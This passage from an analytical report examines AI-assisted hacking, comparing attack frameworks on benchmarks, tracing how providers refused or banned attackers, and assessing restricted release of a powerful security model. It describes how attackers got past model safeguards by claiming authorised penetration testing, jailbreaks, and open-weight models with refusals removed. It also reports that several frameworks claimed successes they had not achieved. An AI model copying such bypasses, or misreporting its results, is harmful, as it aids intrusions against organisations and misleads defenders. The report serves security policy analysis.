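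The researchers ran this test themselves instead of recruiting new novices, so it shows what a beginner could do without measuring what beginners actually manage. It still changes the baseline, because if an unskilled person could do all this with a coding agent in April, a framework published in July accounts for less of what unskilled people can do.

A hacking contest in November 2025 provides more data but a weaker comparison, because the teams chose for themselves whether to use AI. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 120 teams using AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one of the contest's 36 challenges. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human teams. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, a report by the organiser, Hack The Box, puts the AI teams' solve rate at 3.2 times that of the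 human teams. Among teams that had completed a challenge, the advantage shrinks to 70%. Much of the overall gap therefore comes from human teams that solved nothing, some of which may hardly have tried.

Reports on the contest disagree about who benefited most. Help Net Security found the largest advantage in solve rates among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes worse outcomes for less-skilled ones. The reports may be using different measures, since the advantage in speed was greater among the best teams, where AI teams were 4.1 times as fast as human teams, compared with 1.4 times across all teams. Rank is also a poor measure of skill, because a competent team could rank low if its agent worked badly.

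### The same model with and without a framework

None of these experiments separates the framework's effect from the model's. To do that, researchers have to give one model the same tasks with different code around it.

The most favourable result for frameworks comes from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University, which tested six models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. Without help, no model completed an attack on any network, and the best stole a single file. With Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's plans into exact commands, models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more. But the models were from the Claude Sonnet 3.5 generation, nobody was defending the networks, and the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. Incalmo's developers argued that its small set of exploits limited the harm it could do, but Happe points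 out that this is hard to reconcile with their results.

The advantage of a framework is much less reliable with a newer model. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source frameworks with two ordinary coding agents that had only simple instructions, all running on the same DeepSeek model. Each attempted 22 web security challenges twice, for a maximum of 130 points. The coding agents scored 72 and 69, more than nine of the 13 frameworks. CyberStrikeAI scored 55 and solved none of the hard challenges. Its large collection of attack tools doesn't seem to have helped, since it did about as well with many of them removed. Still, the best framework scored 88, so good design can make a difference.

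*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison. GPT-5.2 with little more than a command line solved 54% of 104 web challenges. Four existing frameworks using the same model solved between 50% and 61%, and at least two of them did no better than the model without a framework. The team's own framework, PentestGPT v2, solved 85%. It supplies better tools, estimates how hard each line of attack will be, and stores important findings outside the model's working memory. On a practice company network it took over four of five machines, compared with two for the model without a framework. The 31-point gain on the web challenges is too large to dismiss just because the team designed both the framework and the test.

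| Study | Model with little or no added code | Existing or public frameworks | Best framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ten networks | None fully compromised | Not compared | Five fully and four partly compromised |
| Peng and colleagues, 130 points | 69 and 72, using coding agents | 18 to 88 | 88 |
| Deng and colleagues, 104 challenges | 54% | 50% to 61% | 85% |

Frameworks may matter less as models improve. Deng and colleagues found that five frameworks scored between 27% and 39% with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with the newer GPT-5. They call this convergence because the gap between the highest and lowest scores halved as a proportion of the lowest score. In percentage points, the gap fell only from 12 to 9, and it was 11 among the four frameworks they retested with GPT-5.2.

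The evidence from ordinary programming is a little stronger. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that GPT-4o scored from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the code around it, but Claude Opus only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The Opus range mixes two versions of the model, though.

*Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) shows more clearly how little code a capable attacker needs. Using its 630-line research framework, two different models each took full control of a practice company network in three out of five runs. The cheaper model cost $1.75 an hour. The agents began inside the network, so the test left out the initial break-in. Happe and Cito conclude that the ability to attack comes from the models, and they expect the necessary code to shrink further, although frameworks may keep helping smaller models. If they are right, withholding a framework denies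 attackers something that a competent programmer could soon rewrite. But an even simpler agent got into some machines on the same network and then failed to go further, so the framework's code did help.

Anthropic expects the opposite trend among the most dangerous attackers. It predicts that as AI-assisted techniques become common, the code these attackers build to chain the stages of an attack together will set them apart. Both predictions could come true if public frameworks lose their advantage while skilled groups keep building better private ones.

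Some of a framework's apparent contribution may also come from computing power. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated networks and found that performance rose steadily with each multiplication of the computing power they used. A framework that keeps its agents working longer will therefore tend to score higher, and its user will pay for the extra computing power. A fair test would give every framework the same computing budget.

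None of these benchmark studies tested ARTEX or Cairn. They also measure success against one target at a time, so they don't measure the skilled groups' main gain in the invented example. CyberStrikeAI could perform worse than a plain coding agent on every challenge and still be the better choice for an attacker who wants to run fifty operations from one console.

Attackers already had strong alternatives to ARTEX when it came out in July 2026. CyberStrikeAI and several research frameworks were free. *Spread and Evolution of AI-Based Hacking Tools*, from the South Korean security company AhnLab, describes an attacker, exposed in April, who used Claude Code and another general-purpose agent to direct a campaign that compromised more than 900 systems. AhnLab adds that AI tools helped with particular steps of an attack, but running the infrastructure still took expertise. For attackers with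 that expertise, ARTEX probably did little to improve the chance of breaking into any one target, but it may have considerably increased the number of targets they could attempt. How much it helped novices is unknown. A trial would now have to compare ARTEX with a plain coding agent using the same model and budget, not just with older tools.

### What defenders gain, and when

Defenders can use the same tools and could save a lot of money by doing so. Peng and colleagues report that a thorough manual penetration test costs between $2,500 and $50,000, and that most such projects have to fit into a single week. Deng and colleagues spent about $28.50 on each run of PentestGPT v2 against their practice company network. A real network is bigger and messier, but even at many times that price a small organisation could test itself every month.

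The frameworks' results are less dependable than a professional's. In the tests by Peng and colleagues, eight of the 13 frameworks claimed at least one success they had not achieved. A false success does little harm to an attacker, who soon finds that it is useless. A defender may be worse off, because a framework that stops early after a false success leaves real weaknesses unexamined.

The greater obstacle for defenders is removing the weaknesses they find. If the flaw is in bought software, the maker must write a patch, and every customer must test it and find time to install it. Attackers can use the flaw against each customer until the patch is installed. Some repairs are much quicker, and an organisation could have fixed many of the weaknesses in the Cairn and ARTEX intrusions the same day if somebody had been responsible for them.

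The invented example can also show the effect of the delay, if defenders get the new tool on the day of its release. Say their repairs eventually stop 95% of the 200 weekly breaches, but take 12 weeks and have no effect until then. During those weeks attackers make 2,148 more breaches than they would have made without any AI tools. Afterwards they make 10 a week, 11 fewer than the original 21. At that rate, it takes about 195 weeks, or nearly four years, for the breaches prevented to equal the extra breaches from the first 12 weeks, even if attackers do not improve in the meantime.

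People disagree about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more in the long run. Kapoor and colleagues think that automation favours defenders, because they have better access to their own systems and can analyse what happens there at machine speed. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that cost favours attackers. The most capable AI needs more and more computing power, and defenders may be unable to afford it for all their systems, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. Both arguments are plausible, and the balance may differ between a bank with its own security staff and a school with none.

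Tests of attack ability cannot settle this because, as Sperisen and colleagues note, they leave out whatever AI does for defenders. Sperisen and colleagues call for trials in which people or programs actively defend the target. Such trials cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are, but they would measure the uplift to both attackers and defenders.

Who gets a tool first could matter more than whether it helps attackers or defenders more in the long run. If defenders in the invented example had received the tool 12 weeks before everyone else and finished their repairs in that time, the 2,148 extra breaches would not have happened. This requires organisations to use the head start and everyone with early access to keep the tool from attackers.

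## DeepSeek and other open-weight models: whether the model can be the gate

ARTEX contains no AI model, so a company that supplies one can refuse to serve users of any fork. How many attackers this stops depends on which models they use and where those models run. According to Greig, ARTEX can turn any large language model into a hacking tool, so attackers have many to choose from.

### What a provider can do

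Every request to a hosted model passes through its provider's machines. The provider can train the model to refuse harmful requests and screen requests and answers with separate software. It can also watch for patterns, such as one account probing hundreds of unrelated companies, and close the account. It can check customers' identities before giving them access, and vet them more strictly for its strongest models.

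Deciding which requests to refuse is unusually hard in this field because penetration testers and criminals ask for the same things. Whether a test is legal depends on the system owner's permission, which the provider can't see. The provider would lose honest testers if it refused all such requests, but attackers can lie about having permission. An account's history is better evidence than a single request, but it takes time to build.

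Models also differ a lot in what they refuse. The software company Red Hat (2026) needed a model that would follow attack instructions to test its own protective software. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused every attack prompt. Gemini 3 Flash, another closed model, complied with 25% to 33% of attempts to misuse its tools, and an open-weight Qwen model complied with most of Red Hat's requests. Red Hat was looking for a usable model, not running a systematic study. Attackers who are refused can also rephrase their requests and try again.

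### Attacks that providers stopped or missed

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about thirty organisations. The company noticed the activity in mid-September, then investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it found them and notifying victims. The group had already broken into a few of its targets. Closing the accounts probably limited the damage, but ten days is long compared with the three hours some ARTEX intrusions took.

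OpenAI acted earlier against the attacker Unit 42 described in July 2026, who used a general-purpose agent program and did all the confirmed damage manually. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the targets were organisations in Asia. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused requests that broke its policies. After further attempts, they flagged and disabled an account that OpenAI believes belonged to the campaign, before Unit 42 had shared its findings.

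The attacker did not stop, and Unit 42 thinks that controls at Western providers probably pushed them towards DeepSeek, the most permissive model available. The attacks that DeepSeek directed all failed. Unit 42 attributes this to how the targets were set up, so OpenAI deserves little credit, and thinks that less careful organisations would have been vulnerable. OpenAI's controls may also have missed something. There were signs that the attacker had used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in folders for developing attack code, but Unit 42 recovered no record of those conversations.

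In other cases the providers seem to have noticed too late or not at all. Moses, writing for Amazon, describes a Russian-speaking thief of limited skill who used several commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide* (2026) describes attacks on the same make of firewall. A badly configured server exposed those attacks in early February, and they may have been part of the same campaign.

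Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner breached 14 companies using two ordinary coding agents. The case matters because investigators have not confirmed a novice behind any of the main ARTEX and Cairn intrusions. It suggests that a beginner may do better with a good hosted model than with a special framework, and a hosted model's provider could have stepped in.

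Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarises a WIRED report about attacks between May and August. The victims included healthcare organisations in Argentina and government bodies in Brazil and Colombia. All four groups got past the models' safeguards, often by claiming the work was authorised testing, and ran their campaigns unsupervised for fairly long periods. Two groups had built sophisticated software around the models. The other two were less skilled but still compromised several targets.

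These cases understate how often providers' refusals stop attackers, because an attacker who gives up after a refusal leaves no victim and no report. All four groups CrowdStrike described had left their servers open, so the sample includes only people who got far enough to have something to expose. Providers could publish how many suspected attackers they turn away, but they would not know how many of those people succeeded with another model.

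### The models on attackers' servers

The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on attacker-controlled ARTEX servers, and that the DeepSeek Flash family dominated. It says this is because the models are capable and relatively cheap, and showed no observable safeguards when users presented the work as penetration testing. Bot Mutiny reports that Vapor Panda also ran its ARTEX campaign on DeepSeek.

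*China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Deccan Chronicle, reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. Deepwatch describes suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek's V4 Pro model for reasoning and Anthropic's Claude Code to carry out commands while preparing attacks on US government bodies. If that description is accurate, refusals built into Anthropic's models would have had little effect, because DeepSeek's model was making the decisions.

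The four groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly used versions of Claude and also used DeepSeek, so it is too general to say that attackers use Chinese models. Some attackers evidently thought a more restrictive model was worth the trouble. This doesn't contradict the FBI's finding, which concerns ARTEX users. Most of the attacks by CrowdStrike's groups also probably took place before ARTEX had spread widely.

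It is also unclear how much of DeepSeek's popularity is due to other models' refusals. Most ARTEX consoles seem to have been in Chinese. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China, so users there need an intermediary to reach them, while DeepSeek is a local product. The attacker in Unit 42's case connected to DeepSeek directly but reached the Western models through a third-party service. Many ARTEX users might have chosen DeepSeek for convenience and price even if it had refused as often as Claude.

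DeepSeek's models have some safeguards. TechRadar reports that the security company Check Point found that V4 refused some harmful requests, but its safeguards were easier to get past than those of its rivals.

### Hosted DeepSeek and downloaded DeepSeek

Investigators usually report which model an attacker used, but less often where it was running. The location matters a lot for an open-weight model, because the same weights can run behind a provider's login or on the attacker's own machine.

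| Where the model runs | Who can cut an attacker off |
|---|---|
| Closed model, on servers its developer controls or licenses | The developer or the company reselling access |
| Open-weight model, on its developer's servers | The developer |
| Open-weight model, on another company's servers | That company, though competitors may offer the same model |
| Open-weight model, on machines the attacker owns or rents | Nobody who supplies the model, only a company renting out the machines |

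The attacker Unit 42 studied used DeepSeek's own hosted service, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests or closed the account, as OpenAI did. Unit 42 says the model has minimal safety controls and mentions no action by the company. The lack of a gate in this case was the provider's choice and had nothing to do with the weights being public.

DeepSeek could choose differently, and that would probably inconvenience many attackers, since a hosted service is cheap and needs no special hardware. But DeepSeek has less control than Anthropic, because a customer it turns away can download the same model or get it from another company, while a customer whose account Anthropic closes must find a way back in or settle for another model.

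Most of the usual controls stop working once an attacker runs a downloaded copy of a model. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists access controls, request limits, and monitoring among them. Attacks are also harder to trace to a particular model, because no provider has a record of its use. De Gregorio proposes that developers restrict specific dangerous abilities instead of whole models, for instance by releasing the main weights openly and keeping the most sensitive parts for approved users. De Gregorio concedes that this is technically difficult. The dangerous abilities are also hard to separate from ordinary programming.

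Some products that seem to have no outside provider actually depend on one. De Gregorio's paper describes Xanthorox, a service sold on criminal forums, as a model built for attacks and run on private machines. Google later reported that Xanthorox relied on commercial models whose safeguards its operators had bypassed. The providers of those models could cut off all of Xanthorox's customers at once by blocking its access.

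### T3MP3ST and its missing gatekeeper

T3MP3ST is a free attack framework released in July 2026, and its design principles include "no gatekeeper". Its maker, who goes by Plinius, is well known for bypassing the safeguards of almost every major AI model. *Esta herramienta convierte a Claude Code en un hacker automático* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Plinius wants to open offensive security to people outside a small circle of specialists.

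Users do not have to give T3MP3ST a separate model key because it works through a coding agent already on their computer, such as Claude Code or Codex, and uses that agent's active login. Anthropic still receives each request sent through Claude Code and can refuse it, and OpenAI can do the same with Codex.

If anything, this arrangement makes it easier for the provider to identify and penalize the user. Someone who attacks through their everyday login may lose the account they use for work, and they have probably paid for it with a card in their own name. A careful criminal would use a stolen or disposable account, but the novices T3MP3ST is supposed to attract may not think of that.

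The slogan could still be true for some users. T3MP3ST also works with Hermes, the open-source agent program that Unit 42's attacker combined with DeepSeek. If Hermes runs on a downloaded model, no provider can object. But that freedom comes from the model's release, and T3MP3ST doesn't add to it.

The tool was also less complete than its publicity suggested. Miranda reports that in July only the assistant for initial exploration was fully working, and the assistants for later stages of an attack had no AI behind them. The project nevertheless claimed to have solved 90.1% of 104 security challenges, and 21 of 40 in a separate academic test. It achieved the second result with Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model whose provider could have refused. OECD's *AI Tool T3MP3ST Automates Hacking with Claude Code*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the tool as a hazard with no reported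 harm.

### Stolen model accounts

Attackers who can't or won't open their own account can steal someone else's. Amazon found that ARTEX users did this from decoy machines' records of the agents' requests between 3 October and 5 November 2026. According to Moses, some of the requests contained the working memory of attack campaigns, which let Amazon see what the agents were doing elsewhere.

The agents were looking for programs that companies use to connect their software to AI models. These programs store the keys to a company's model accounts, so one break-in can give access to several providers. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that this evidence comes from decoys, not victims. It is good evidence of what the attackers wanted, but not of how often they succeeded against real companies.

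*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that planted fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy machines. Over six days in late August and early September, what appears to have been a single operator stole 53 of them. Within ten seconds of each theft, the operator tried to use the credentials to run the cheapest model on Amazon's AI service. The speed means the process was automated, and the choice of the cheapest model suggests a quick check that the credentials worked. Nothing connects this operator to ARTEX.

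Google has seen the same interest in real intrusions. It found that hackers target proprietary AI models to steal credentials and take over a victim's cloud resources, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Stolen accounts weaken a provider's controls but don't remove them. Identity checks don't stop the thief, because the provider checked the real customer, and the thief pays nothing. But the model still refuses whatever it would refuse the owner, and the provider can still notice that a customer who used to summarise invoices has started scanning foreign networks. The owner may also notice when the bill arrives.

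Some intruders also try to get computing hardware through their victims' accounts. Sysdig describes one who used stolen credentials to run hosted models at a victim's expense and then started servers with graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. SecurityBrief US, citing a Google report, describes an intruder who switched on AI services in a victim's cloud account and asked for a higher limit on graphics hardware. Google disabled accounts and other assets behind several such campaigns. A request for a higher limit gives the cloud company a useful chance to check with the customer, since it can easily phone a small firm that suddenly wants a lot of graphics hardware.

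### How far open-weight models trail

If the strongest closed models refuse to help attackers, the protection this gives depends mostly on how much more capable they are than models without such a gate. Researchers usually measure that gap in time, by counting the months between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it.

On this definition, a closed provider's refusals can keep an ability from attackers only until open-weight models catch up. If closed models gain a dangerous ability in January and open-weight models gain it eight months later, even perfect refusals can withhold it only until September.

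The most recent public estimate of how capable open-weight models are in attacks is a remark by Sam Rubin of Unit 42, who told Sabin in November 2026 that they "are getting close to frontier-level capabilities" and that organisations were suffering from their use with ARTEX and Cairn. Rubin sees many intrusions but did not give a number or a test.

The available measurements date from late 2025. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, based on an index of general ability that combines many benchmarks. In September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It found the largest gap in software engineering and security tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Together, these results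 suggest that the lag on security work was then longer than three months. Both sides have since released much better models, and the lag may have grown or shrunk.

A single number would be misleading even if it were current, because the tests of frameworks showed that an attacker can make up part of the gap by giving a cheap model more computing power or better code around it.

The lag between open-weight and closed models hardly matters for many attacks. ARTEX users chose DeepSeek Flash above all other models, though it is a cheap line and not DeepSeek's strongest. Most of the known intrusions relied on weak passwords and old flaws, and a model that can find these is just as useful to an attacker when a closed provider has a better one. The lag matters more for harder work, such as discovering unknown flaws in well-tested software.

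In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar (2026) describes an informal test of about 100 agents running on open-weight models with their refusals removed. He told them to break into his own online accounts, and in five hours they got into five, three through software flaws and two by guessing passwords. They did not reach his main email, password manager or bank, and they found no previously unknown flaws in other companies' products. The test was short and covered only one person's accounts, but the results fit the idea that open-weight models were by then more of a danger to weakly protected systems than to well-protected ones.

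### Safeguards in downloaded models

Developers train open-weight models to refuse some requests, as they do with closed ones. Shankar found that an unmodified open model took a fair amount of persuading to attack anything. But anyone who has the weights can change them, and removing the refusals takes far less effort than training a model. De Gregorio concludes that requiring developers to prevent this is technically infeasible once the weights are public.

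Several research groups have tried to make the safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) trained models to resist later attempts to restore dangerous knowledge, including about cyberattacks. The safeguards survived most attempts in the researchers' own tests, but the models lost some general ability.

Qi and colleagues (2024) then re-examined this method and another in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that modest changes to the test conditions could make the protection fail. Their main warning is that a developer can try only a limited number of attacks before release, while anyone who downloads the model can keep trying afterwards and share a single success as a new copy of the model.

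Leaving dangerous material out of the training data has given more durable results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text relevant to biological weapons before training. The resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods, and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use the information when somebody supplied it in a prompt or through a search tool.

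That limit would be serious for hacking, because an attack agent can normally use the internet and existing security tools. The approach also suits biology better than hacking. A developer can leave out detailed virology and still have a good general assistant, but much of what an attacker needs to know about networks, operating systems and faulty code also makes a model useful to programmers. A developer that left it out would have a worse product and lose sales to rivals that kept it in. Stronger safeguards might still slow down people who lack the skill to remove them, at least until someone else publishes a modified copy.

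### The cost of computing power

The larger open-weight models need several data-centre graphics processors, which are expensive to buy and are rented by the hour. Customers of a hosted model share that cost, which is one reason attackers may prefer it even when a downloaded copy would give them more freedom.

Vapor Panda used 1.4 billion tokens to plan one intrusion. At an illustrative price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost $140, and at $5 per million it would cost $7,000. The gap shows why a cheap model is attractive to a group with 200 targets. A state can afford either amount, but the difference would matter to an amateur.

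According to slabb, Reuters described a series of attacks with Cairn that breached more than 100 companies at a cost of roughly $50 each. The whole series would have cost about $5,000, which is very little for a criminal group that can sell what it steals.

Cost may still limit how widely attackers search. In the campaign that Unit 42 studied, the agent found 25,209 potentially vulnerable systems in China but sampled only about 100 and checked roughly 40. Unit 42 thinks the agent narrowed the search to save computing power. An attacker with a bigger budget could have checked them all, and falling prices will make that possible on smaller budgets.

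If an attacker rents hardware to run the model, the cloud company can close the account. But the company is less able to spot misuse than a model provider. It can see that the customer is running an AI model, as thousands of its other customers do, but it normally can't see the requests. If the attacks come from a different server, the cloud company may never receive a complaint.

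## Claude Mythos Preview: releasing a capability to vetted users only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to put on general sale. The model was built for general use, but Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) ranked it above all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had already used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old.

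Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models soon, and thought some of them might not take the same care. It restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything comparable. The argument from forks doesn't apply to this restriction, because nobody outside Anthropic has a copy to fork. Cobalt Strike's sellers also screened their customers, but they gave each one a complete program, whereas Anthropic's customers use Mythos Preview through hosted services.

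### Who received it, and on what terms

The 11 launch partners were mostly large technology companies: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, and the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom. The others were the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code, and to run penetration tests on their own systems.

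Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free usage, the price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned where they could, and Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days.

On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They are based in more than 15 countries, and many work in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

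### Many flaws found, few repaired

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's figure is more useful because it counts repairs. Anthropic did not give the total number of the 10,000 flaws that its partners had repaired.

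It did publish the stages of its own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects.

| Stage of the open-source scan, to 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | About 530 |
| Of those, patched | 75 |

If the unchecked flaws are confirmed as serious at the same rate as the checked ones, the scan found about 3,900 serious flaws. Maintainers had received reports of 530 of these, roughly one in seven, and had patched about one in seven of those reported, so about 98% of the total still had no patch. The calculation is approximate because some of the 530 reports rely on the model's own severity ratings.

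Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it may have missed unannounced patches. It also conceded that maintainers, often volunteers, were overloaded. Some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code moved much faster, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic did not break these flaws down by severity, so they may have been easier to fix. Still, the speed of repair seems to have depended more on who was responsible for the code than on which model found the flaw.

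### How far ahead the model was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) compares Anthropic's description with the public evidence. It assesses finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills, and reaches different conclusions about each.

Epoch AI combined about 15 security benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch AI says some sceptics had called the two models equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or from older tests on which both models scored near the maximum. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a step up from earlier models and a significant improvement on simulated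 attacks with many stages.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that used Mythos Preview, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more to look for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. The startup AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it.

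The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library, had already checked it with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview did better than the earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in this work were fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, both of which save human reviewers time.

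These findings support the decision to restrict the model. Defenders outside the programme could already find many flaws with public models, whereas releasing this one would have given attackers an unusual ability to exploit them. Defenders also have some use for that ability, because they write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. The restriction would not have prevented most of the known ARTEX and Cairn intrusions, which relied on weak passwords and old flaws.

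### From restricted access to general sale

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it knew of no developer, including itself, with safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later it put Claude Fable 5 on sale. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that this is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which remained restricted. The safeguards were presumably almost finished on 2 June, since Anthropic says testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them in the weeks before the launch.

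Fable 5 relies on classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told, according to The Hacker News (2026). The security classifier covers most stages of an attack, not just writing exploits. Anyone could now be a customer, and Anthropic decided request by request what Fable 5 would do for them.

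On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everybody. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, meaning a way around the safeguards. The company argued that the jailbreak had revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could also find.

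Two weeks later, the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The remaining restrictions ended on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic withdrew the models, according to Axios's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, The Free Press Journal reports.

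Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours of receiving the order, which Autumn-27 and ThreatBook could not do with their frameworks. But the defenders Anthropic had approved for Mythos 5 also lost access and had to switch to other models.

In August Anthropic began offering results from Mythos 5 without giving customers access to the model. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that checks a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. The customer cannot ask it for an exploit. This suits defenders well if they need to fix flaws rather than test whether someone could break in.

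### How much time defenders gained

Fable 5 went on general sale nine weeks after Mythos Preview was announced. That gap is a poor measure of vetted users' lead over attackers, because Fable 5's safeguards blocked the abilities attackers would want most.

A rival model caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months, at least on one test. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 100% on ExploitBench. In June, Epoch AI could still use that benchmark to distinguish between the strongest models. OpenAI also blocked exploit writing for ordinary users, so this release did not give attackers unrestricted use of the ability either.

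The lead ends when a comparable open-weight model is available. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (December 2026 to June 2027) and warned that some might release them without safeguards.

Epoch AI's trend gives another rough estimate. If a model was seven months ahead of the trend in April, the trend would reach its level in November. In late 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed models by three months on general ability. If they trail the trend by the same amount, they would reach that level around February 2027, or later if their lag on security work is longer.

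No published test seems to compare a current open-weight model with Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so nobody can say with confidence whether one has matched it. AISLE's result suggests that Mythos Preview's lead in finding flaws was short from the start. Its lead in exploiting them may have given defenders as much as eight months by early December.

The May figures cover only the first six weeks of that time, when most of the work went into finding flaws. How useful the lead was depends on how many repairs followed. A joint report by the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute and OWASP, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that organisations were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers who exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

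### OpenAI's programme and its terms

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a vetting program for security users on 5 February, two months before Project Glasswing, and aimed it at a wider group. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI added tiers in April, so that users who passed stricter identity checks could use more capable models.

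The two companies' programmes have since become more alike. In August OpenAI introduced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. In October Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into the highest one.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive work | Daybreak Blue: general models with adjusted safeguards | Defense Access: incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws |
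| Offensive testing | Daybreak Red: specialised security models | Red Team Access: up to 75 users per organisation |
| Testing critical infrastructure | No separate tier | Specialized Access: up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government |
| Individuals | Can apply for Daybreak Blue | Can apply for Defense Access only |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires individuals to show a government photo ID, and they may also have to take a live selfie. A company that wants to do penetration testing must confirm that it runs background checks and secures its accounts, and must prove its experience, for example with an accreditation. A small testing firm without an accreditation can show a year of registered business, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. Anthropic aims to decide within two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, but high demand has slowed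 Red Team decisions.

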